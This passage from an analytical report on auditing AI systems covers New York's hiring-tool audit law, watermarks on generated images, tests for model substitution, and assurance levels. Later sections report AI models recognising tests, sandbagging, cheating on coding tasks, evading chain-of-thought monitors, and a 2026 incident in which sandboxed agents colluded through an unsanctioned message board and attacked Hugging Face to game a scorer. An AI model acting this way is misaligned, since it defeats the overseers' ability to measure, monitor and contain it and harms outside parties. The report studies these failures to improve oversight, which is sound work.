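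Observers of motorcyclists did not have this problem because they could see who was riding. To find violators, an outsider has to be able to see whether a duty applies as well as whether it has been met. The researchers suggested applying the law to any software that reduces information about job seekers to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would help, but an outsider would still have to find out which employers had bought such software. The researchers also proposed a single public register of audits.

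### Why employers might hide an audit

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers did post, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell short of that threshold. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

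An employer with a bad audit result has a good reason not to post it. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Suppose that posting a low ratio adds a 10 per cent chance of a discrimination case that would cost $10 million. Posting would then cost the employer $1 million on average, which is more than a year of maximum fines, so breaking the law would be cheaper even if the city detected every missing audit.

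The posted ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general. Even the posted reports had gaps, because the city's rules let auditors leave out groups that made up less than 2 per cent of the data. Auditors omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, many of them for indigenous groups.

The law may still have done some good. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. No one knows whether its applicants now face less discrimination, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

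### The city's own checks

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff had tested the complaint system from outside by telephoning the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that one caller was told to complain to the employer. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.)

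The department received very few complaints in those two years (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). A better hotline might not have brought in many more. Rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave the score, so a lack of complaints is almost no evidence that employers are complying.

The department also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. These were not proven breaches, but the gap is hard to blame on secrecy, because the companies had already put their audits online. The department seems to have lacked the expertise to assess them. According to DLA Piper's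 account, when judging possible violations it neither used its workbook for such reviews nor sought the help available from the city's technology office.

The review had a more basic flaw. The department took the 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits, so the sample could not include employers that had posted nothing, even if the law clearly applied to them.

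The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to interview employers, ask for demonstrations of their tools and read the documentation. These steps could show whether the law applies to a particular employer. But the department declined to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to study why complaints were so rare. Without either, it will mostly use its better methods on employers that someone has already noticed.

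Sources disagree on whether the department can start investigations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such power, whereas Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's audit describes such enforcement as allowed but rarely used. Stricter enforcement may be coming anyway. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

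### Marks on AI-generated images

An outsider can test an image generator by making a picture, saving it and checking for a mark that shows it was made with AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It also requires people who use AI to make deep fakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video, to disclose that the content is artificial.

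Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They made at least two images with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They read each company's documentation, inspected the files and ran the available detection software. The table groups their results by type of generator.

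| Kind of generator | Number tested | Some machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Company connects to other firms' models online | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model runs on the Hugging Face platform | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Both totals include generators that do not consistently mark their images. Five of the 19 generators with machine-readable marks put them on only some of their images. Five of the nine with visible labels let users remove them by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The paper's abstract gives 8 per cent for visible labels, apparently because it counts only the other four.

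The duties did not yet apply when the researchers ran their tests, so the results do not measure compliance. The researchers gave 1 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since changed parts of the Act's timetable, so that date may not hold for every generator. The results do show where enforcement will be hardest. Images often lacked marks when a smaller company had built the app on someone else's model, even if the model's developer marked images in its own products. The duty falls on the many companies that run the apps, most of them outside the EU, although the few that develop the models could build in a mark more easily.

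An image could carry a watermark that the researchers failed to find. An invisible watermark is a slight change to the pixels that only the right detector can recognise, and the researchers found detectors for only two kinds. Meta, for example, claimed to use an invisible watermark but had not released the software to detect it. If companies had to publish their detectors, outsiders could check for the watermarks themselves. But forgers could use the same detectors to test whether they had removed a watermark, which is a reason to give some detectors only to regulators.

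A mark present when a user downloads an image may not last. Twelve of the 19 generators recorded the image's origin in its metadata, the text stored in the file with the picture, and six relied on this alone. Social media platforms often strip metadata automatically from uploaded photographs. A watermark in the pixels is sturdier, but *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the methods, warns that geometric changes can damage one added after the image is made. Cropping and rotation are familiar examples. The survey favours watermarks that the model adds while generating the image.

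The law requires companies' marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". To test robustness, an inspector should crop and compress the image, post it on a few platforms, download it again and check whether the mark is still there. Rijsbosch and colleagues' figures cover only freshly saved images, so the share of marks that would pass this test is probably lower.

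Even a durable mark helps only if people can draw a conclusion from it. Finding a mark is good evidence that an image is artificial, but finding none is very weak evidence that it is real. Suppose 38 of every 100 fake images carry a mark when made, and half of those lose it as they spread. A viewer who checks all 100 will find 19 marks and may wrongly trust the other 81 images. The real share of marked images could be higher, because the largest companies mark their images more often and probably produce more images. But someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark.

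### Is this the model that was assessed?

Even an excellent safety assessment of one model provides little evidence about a service that runs a different one. A company may compress a model to save money, change its instructions or replace it with a cheaper one, all without changing the name users see. A tester cannot tell whether the model has changed by asking one question twice, because language models generate text partly at random and the same model will often give two different answers.

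Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a standard problem in statistics, that of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain a reference, such as a saved copy of the assessed model or its developer's official service.
2. Send the same prompts many times to the reference and to the service under test, with the same settings.
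3. Calculate a number for how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles, and calculate the difference between the piles. Repeat this many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces.
5. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random deals give a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the service and the reference behave differently.

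Suppose the prompt is to name a colour, and the reference answers "blue" 60 times in 100 while the service does so 40 times in 100. If all 200 answers were shuffled and dealt into two groups of 100, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that something has changed. If each gave only ten answers, with six "blue" from the reference and four from the service, about two-thirds of random deals would produce a gap at least as large, and the test would give no good evidence of a change. Real answers are usually longer than one word, so the tester also needs a way to measure how similar two passages are.

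Gao and colleagues released a million model outputs, including outputs from compressed and watermarked versions of the same models. Anyone who invents a new test can use them to measure how often it detects a known change.

The test has since found apparent substitutions in commercial services. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It applied the test to three providers and eight model configurations, using questions from two sets of hard mathematics and science problems and two sets of harmful requests. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both the mathematics and the science questions. A separate method, which tries to identify a model from its characteristic responses, gave broadly consistent results.

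A difference does not prove fraud. At the 5 per cent threshold, a tester who makes 20 comparisons of faithful services should expect one false alarm. The official service might also have changed between the two sets of questions, or the provider might have added harmless instructions. Even a different model is not necessarily less safe, though the original safety assessment may not apply to it.

A pass is even weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass does not certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled questions. Suppose a service sends 5 per cent of requests to a cheaper model that says "blue" 40 per cent of the time instead of 60. The service will then say "blue" 59 per cent of the time, and a hundred answers could not reveal the difference. A service could also pass a test about colours while giving dangerous answers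 about chemistry.

Finding the right model to compare against can be an even bigger obstacle. Comparing a reseller with a developer's official service shows whether the reseller passes on what the developer sells, but not whether the developer sells the model that it gave to its safety assessors. Checking that requires evidence kept from the assessment. The assessors could record the model's answers to a set of secret prompts, then repeat the prompts on the public service each month from ordinary customer accounts. Any audited firm may treat auditors differently from its users, so the firm should not know which accounts belong to the testers.

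### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to see more than a system's answers. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful answer, whereas an outsider has to guess. She can also study how the model reached an answer, and train a copy further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Documents about how the developer built and tested the model can help her decide where to look.

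The difference matters most when a system refuses a request. A black-box tester who asks for help with a biological weapon and gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or gave an answer that a separate filter blocked. The three cases carry very different risks if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter. The model may also have refused because it recognised the test.

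*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends outside tests and treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Such tests work in much the same way on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. Once a system is on sale, testers do not need special permission, so the developer has less control over what they ask or publish. But the developer can still close their accounts or change the product before anyone repeats the test.

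The papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. Whether it is enough depends on the claim being tested. A tester can check from outside whether images carry a mark, or whether a chatbot gives worse answers in one language than another, but cannot establish that a model is incapable of helping with a weapon or that the developer ran the tests it describes.

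An auditor with more access still has to decide what to do with it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules under New York's law leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer who hires the auditor often cannot grant much access, because another company built the tool and holds its code and training data.

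Outside tests, like the road tests of Volkswagen's diesels, are probably most useful for deciding where to demand inside access. An AI regulator could start with a few thousand prompts if it has the power to demand an explanation when the answers look wrong.

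## Experiments on whether model tests measure safety

Developers usually support a claim that a model is safe by reporting the tests it passed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described a new test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, while Astra did so in 0 per cent.

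### What a clean result shows

The value of a result like this depends first on the number of trials. If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time is about

3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty clean trials therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, and 3,000 support a claim of below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, a developer needs 3 million clean trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

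The trials also have to be independent. A tester who rewords 30 scenarios a hundred times each has run 3,000 trials, but if the model either always passes or always fails a given scenario, those trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones.

Applying the bound to real use requires two further assumptions, one of which is that real use resembles the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, warns that some of its error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because OpenAI built those tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Such tests probably overstate how often the model fails in ordinary use, but they can still miss a kind of request that nobody thought to include. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across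 settings".

The other assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesels violated this assumption. If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does, then out of 3,000 trials without a failure, only the 300 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper bound on its failure rate is therefore 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound.

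### Can models recognise a test?

Models can often tell tests from real use, at least when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

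These scores are probably higher than the rate at which models notice tests unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, assuming, without testing it, that the models answered honestly. The scores also depend on the examples used. Every model, regardless of its developer, judged sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 to be especially realistic.

Evidence that models recognise tests unprompted comes from the chain of thought, the text that reasoning models write before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert misbehaviour that included OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) gave more detail. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during a stretch of training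 that rewarded success at tasks. This stretch came before any safety training and contained no alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

More recent models also show awareness of being tested. In system cards published in June 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness significant and "not always verbalized", and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. But how often models mention being tested varies greatly between tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that the models very rarely mentioned being in a test, though it considered silent awareness likely.

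A model's answers also seem to be a poor guide to whether its internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internals anyone can inspect. In each model, a simple measurement of internal activity separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, although it may partly have picked up differences in subject and style. Yet about 94 per cent or more of each model's answers showed no stated awareness of being tested, and such statements were hardly more common for the prompts that looked most test-like on the internal measurement.

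The rate of stated awareness also depended on how the answers were graded, so a published rate means little without the grading instructions. Heidari and colleagues used another AI model as the grader. On a cautious scale from 0 to 3, it found some sign of awareness in roughly 3 to 6 per cent of answers from the trained versions of two of the models. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave 57 to 67 per cent of those answers a score above zero.

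### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model might notice that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Only acting on it violates the second assumption.

Researchers can check whether reasoning about being in a test affects a model's actions by adding statements about it to the model's reasoning or removing them. According to Heidari and colleagues, such reasoning reduced covert misbehaviour in the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Some of the apparent benefit of training the models not to scheme may therefore have come from their recognising the tests. In a later experiment, awareness of being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test.

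Other experiments, however, found weak or inconsistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two. In one, adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models. In the other, changing models' internal signals had effects that differed in size and direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied only one model's behaviour in depth.

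Whether a model behaves more or less safely when it recognises a test may depend on what it thinks the test is for. A model has a reason to refuse a dangerous request if it believes the test measures safety, but a reason to comply if it believes the test measures capability. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the second belief predicts compliance. OpenAI adds that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that the testers reward obedience. A test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

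A model's score may also reflect what it knows about tests even if it never mentions them. In another experiment that Heidari and colleagues describe, researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". That seems right even though the measured effects are mixed, because a tester who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether the model is safe or is behaving well because it has detected the test. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output so often stated that it was in a test. A regulator should prefer such a refusal to a favourable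 report that mentions the problem only in a footnote, but a law that simply requires an outside assessment may reward the favourable report.

### Asking auditors to find a planted flaw

Researchers have also tested auditors on models with a planted flaw. Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise in 2025, in which the flaw was a hidden objective. It inspired a harder exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

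*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the second exercise. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. For each game, one team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that were honest. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

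| Stage | What the auditors could do | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game, with simple models | Read answers and write prompts | 40 person-hours | Missed one of the two sandbaggers |
| Final game, first phase | Also examine the models' internals | 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Final game, second phase | Also train the models | 80 person-hours | Classified 2 of 5 models correctly |

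In the first phase of the final game, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. They judged one of the five models correctly, while guessing would have got two or three right on average. Applied to the deterrence condition, this means a guilty model had a 50 per cent chance of a finding against it and an innocent one had a 100 per cent chance. If fines had followed these findings, larger fines would have strengthened the incentive to cheat.

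The auditors had access to the models' internals in that phase, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for a rigorous audit, but this access was evidently not sufficient. Measurements of internal activity pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to trust.

Training worked better. The auditors restored each sandbagger's full ability by training it on a single correct answer to a test question. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do does not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models in this way to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they suspect it.

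The exercise involved ten models and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate how often auditors would fail in general. The first team had also directly trained models to sandbag, as a dishonest developer might. A model that came to sandbag on its own could be easier to catch, because it might write down its plan, or harder, because it might resist the training.

### One model, three scores

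When researchers plant a flaw, they know what a test should find. In an ordinary test nobody knows the right answer, and the result can depend on how the tester treats awkward cases. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, encountered an extreme example when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026).

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gave the model more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

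| How METR could count an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester excludes those six tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent, so how the tester counts cheating determines whether tasks of this length fall within the model's time horizon.

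None of the three methods is clearly correct, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have solved it honestly. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could have quoted only the 11.3-hour figure without saying anything false.

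METR published all three figures, although OpenAI had to approve the post first. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions. But METR also noted that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public material.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught the cheating and some attempts to conceal it, it would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. A future model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection.

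A clean test result does not remove this worry, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 60 per cent chance of being harmless, a 30 per cent chance of misbehaving openly and a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving only when it thinks nobody is watching. A clean test rules out open misbehaviour, so the total chance of harmful tendencies falls from 40 to 14 per cent. The test was worth running, but the chance that the model hides its misbehaviour has risen from 10 to 14 per cent, and repeating the test will not reduce it.

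### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers hope that reading a model's chain of thought will show whether the model is harmless or hiding its misbehaviour. METR praised OpenAI for not penalising its model during training for what it wrote in its chain of thought, because such penalties could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

A change in what the model writes can still be hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could avoid a penalty by falsifying a log. Near the end of its capability training, it misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs and reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it in 54.9 per cent. The released version misbehaved in 0.7 per cent of runs and reasoned about grading or monitoring in 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing about graders. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

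This kind of evidence has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

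The admission is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from it. It is also limited, since the evasion happened largely in tests where OpenAI had told the model to evade. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it reported that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

However, the loss of monitorability could affect some of the evidence that Astra is safer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor that relies partly on the chain of thought catches 80 cases. If the newer model misbehaves 80 times and the monitor catches 40, the number of flags halves although misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth. To rule this out, someone would have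 to examine what the model actually did in a sample of unflagged tasks.

Competition may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If keeping reasoning readable reduces performance somewhat, each developer may give it up unless all of them have to keep it, just as Schelling's hockey players go without helmets unless a rule requires everyone to wear them.

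### Which claims can tests support?

Current tests can show that a model has a capability. If a model finds a previously unknown security flaw, and the testers have ruled out cheating, then it is capable of finding one, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. Tests can also show that a safeguard failed, and one verified failure is enough.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Evidence that the capability is missing is stronger if the tester has tried to train a copy of the model to do the task and failed. In experiments on models that researchers had made to sandbag, this kind of training recovered the full ability of every model, but only when it used questions from the same test.

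The claim that a model has no harmful tendencies has the weakest support. Supporting it requires many independent trials, realistic scenarios and a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, and no tester can yet guarantee that consistency. Reading the model's chain of thought helps less than it did a year ago. Partly in response to this difficulty, some proposals would grade audits by assurance level, which is how much confidence the auditor's evidence justifies.

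As with safety frameworks, a narrow statement is easier to enforce. An official with the logs can check that "Astra stayed within its authorised target in all n trials of this test, without production safeguards". On the most favourable reading, that result means the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The official cannot use logs to confirm the general statement that "Astra stays within its authorised target".

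## Audits with inside access and investigations of AI incidents

OpenAI holds the logs that would settle a narrow claim about Astra, and the settings that determine whether a safeguard runs on every product. Auditors can check logs and settings like these only if the developer gives them access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's safety claims and also judge the developer against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

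The audits would cover deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover the whole company, because a finding that is true of one model can mislead people about its developer. An auditor may examine the best-known product and miss a riskier internal model. This risk became real in the summer of 2026, when a model that OpenAI used only internally was responsible for most of an attack on another company. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when other software lets it chain many actions. A company may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

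### Four levels of assurance

People who rely on an audit need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each including the access given at the levels below it. The conclusions in the table paraphrase their examples.

| Level | Time | Access added at this level | What an auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; some internal documents | In three weeks we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's practice may differ from its documents |
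| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and release decisions; staff in several departments | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rule for this model | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years | The internals of every model; training data; internal messages about safety; any system or decision | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size has taken place | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
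| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; sites and staff at short notice | The company kept to an agreed limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest difference is between the second and third levels. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Volkswagen, PIP and Arconic would all have violated that assumption. An AAL-2 auditor might still have caught PIP by asking for its invoices, but only if purchasing was among the areas she sampled.

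Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon, but they said both dates were uncertain. For now, the audits a regulator could require would probably catch carelessness but could not be relied on to catch fraud.

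### Checking a developer against its own framework

Checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework is one of the more manageable audits, because the developer has already written down what it should be doing. Someone still has to decide who does the review, when, and how deeply. An accounting firm knows how to trace a decision through a company's records but may not notice that a cyberattack test used the wrong settings. A specialist in AI testing is more likely to catch that error but may not know how to trace the decision, so a joint team may work better than either alone.

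A review before each release can stop a breach, but the developer will press for a quick answer to avoid delaying the launch. A yearly review is cheaper and less rushed, but by the time it finds a skipped test, the model may have been in use for months. In either case, the reviewer can check only that the developer took each promised step, or can also judge whether it did so properly. Judging how well the steps were done is much more useful but leaves more room for argument.

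Who chooses the files also matters. Suppose a developer makes 40 release decisions in a year, counting updates and internal releases, and skips a required test in four of them. A reviewer who picks ten files at random has a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four. If the company picks the ten files, she may well find nothing. Reading all 40 would remove the problem if the list is complete, which she can test by comparing it with records of what the company's computers were running.

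She then has to report her findings in a way that people can use. A test that finished two days late and a test that never happened are both breaches, so the public would learn little from a statement that the developer did not comply. Listing each breach and its seriousness would be better, with confidential details going to the board or a regulator.

### One safety claim, audited

Many of the most important claims go beyond whether a developer followed its procedures. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building audits around attempts to verify or falsify claims such as "our safeguards block help with biological weapons".

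The auditor first has to establish what the claim means. "Block" could mean that the model refuses, that a separate filter stops the answer, or that the company suspends the user's account. "Help" could include giving a fact found in any biology textbook. Suppose the developer agrees to a more precise claim, that on every product that uses the model, a filter stops at least 99% of requests of the kinds biosecurity specialists have listed as prohibited, including disguised requests. The table shows an illustrative audit of this claim.

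| Evidence | What the auditor does | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Company records | Lists every product, customer and internal tool that can reach the model, and checks the filter's settings and history for each | A product that ran without the filter |
| The developer's tests | Reads all the results, including the bad ones, and repeats a sample | Repeat tests that give much worse results |
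| Live tests | Has specialists try new and disguised requests | Clearly more than 1 in 100 getting through |
| Unannounced samples | Sends requests from ordinary accounts on random days | A filter that is missing or weaker than the audited one |
| Staff interviews | Asks engineers and sales staff in private who can switch the filter off, and when anyone last did | An undisclosed exception that the records confirm |

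If 9 of 300 test requests get through, the claim is almost certainly false, because a filter that stopped 99 in 100 requests would let through 9 or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests. The original wording is easier to refute, since a single answer that gave real help would disprove it. A specialist would have to confirm that the answer was correct, because an answer that looks dangerous may be useless.

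Unannounced samples guard against a filter that works only while the auditor is watching. If the filter is off one day in ten, sampling on one random day has a 10 per cent chance of catching it off, while sampling on 20 random days has an 88 per cent chance. The testers would need written permission, because sending such requests from an ordinary account would otherwise break the developer's rules and perhaps the law. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith.

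The claim could also pass every check in the table while the protection failed. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the developer suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10 per cent per account, but an attacker who can open ten accounts again has a 63 per cent chance. The auditor therefore needs to find out how well the developer recognises a suspended user who opens a new account, even though the claim does not mention this.

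Even a good audit would leave several things unknown. Real attackers may be more inventive than the specialists, or may ask several companies' models for different parts of the answer, each of which looks innocent on its own. The audit also would not show how much the model would help someone trying to build a weapon, because that depends on laboratory skills and materials as well as information.

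The closest real example among the new evaluation programmes is much narrower. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report and said it would consider granting wider access and publication rights after this one.

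### What the 2026 investigations found

The claim that a test environment is sealed should be among the easiest to audit, because an auditor can place a harmless program inside and see whether it can reach anything outside. Two developers learned in 2026 that their test environments were not sealed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an incident involving about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had put in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. Most or all of the agents were supposed to complete hacking exercises. On 8 July, an agent that could not legitimately solve its task set up a message board through a shared service inside OpenAI. The agents used it to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the exercise's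 automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The separation between agents had therefore been failing for at least a month before anyone outside the company was harmed.

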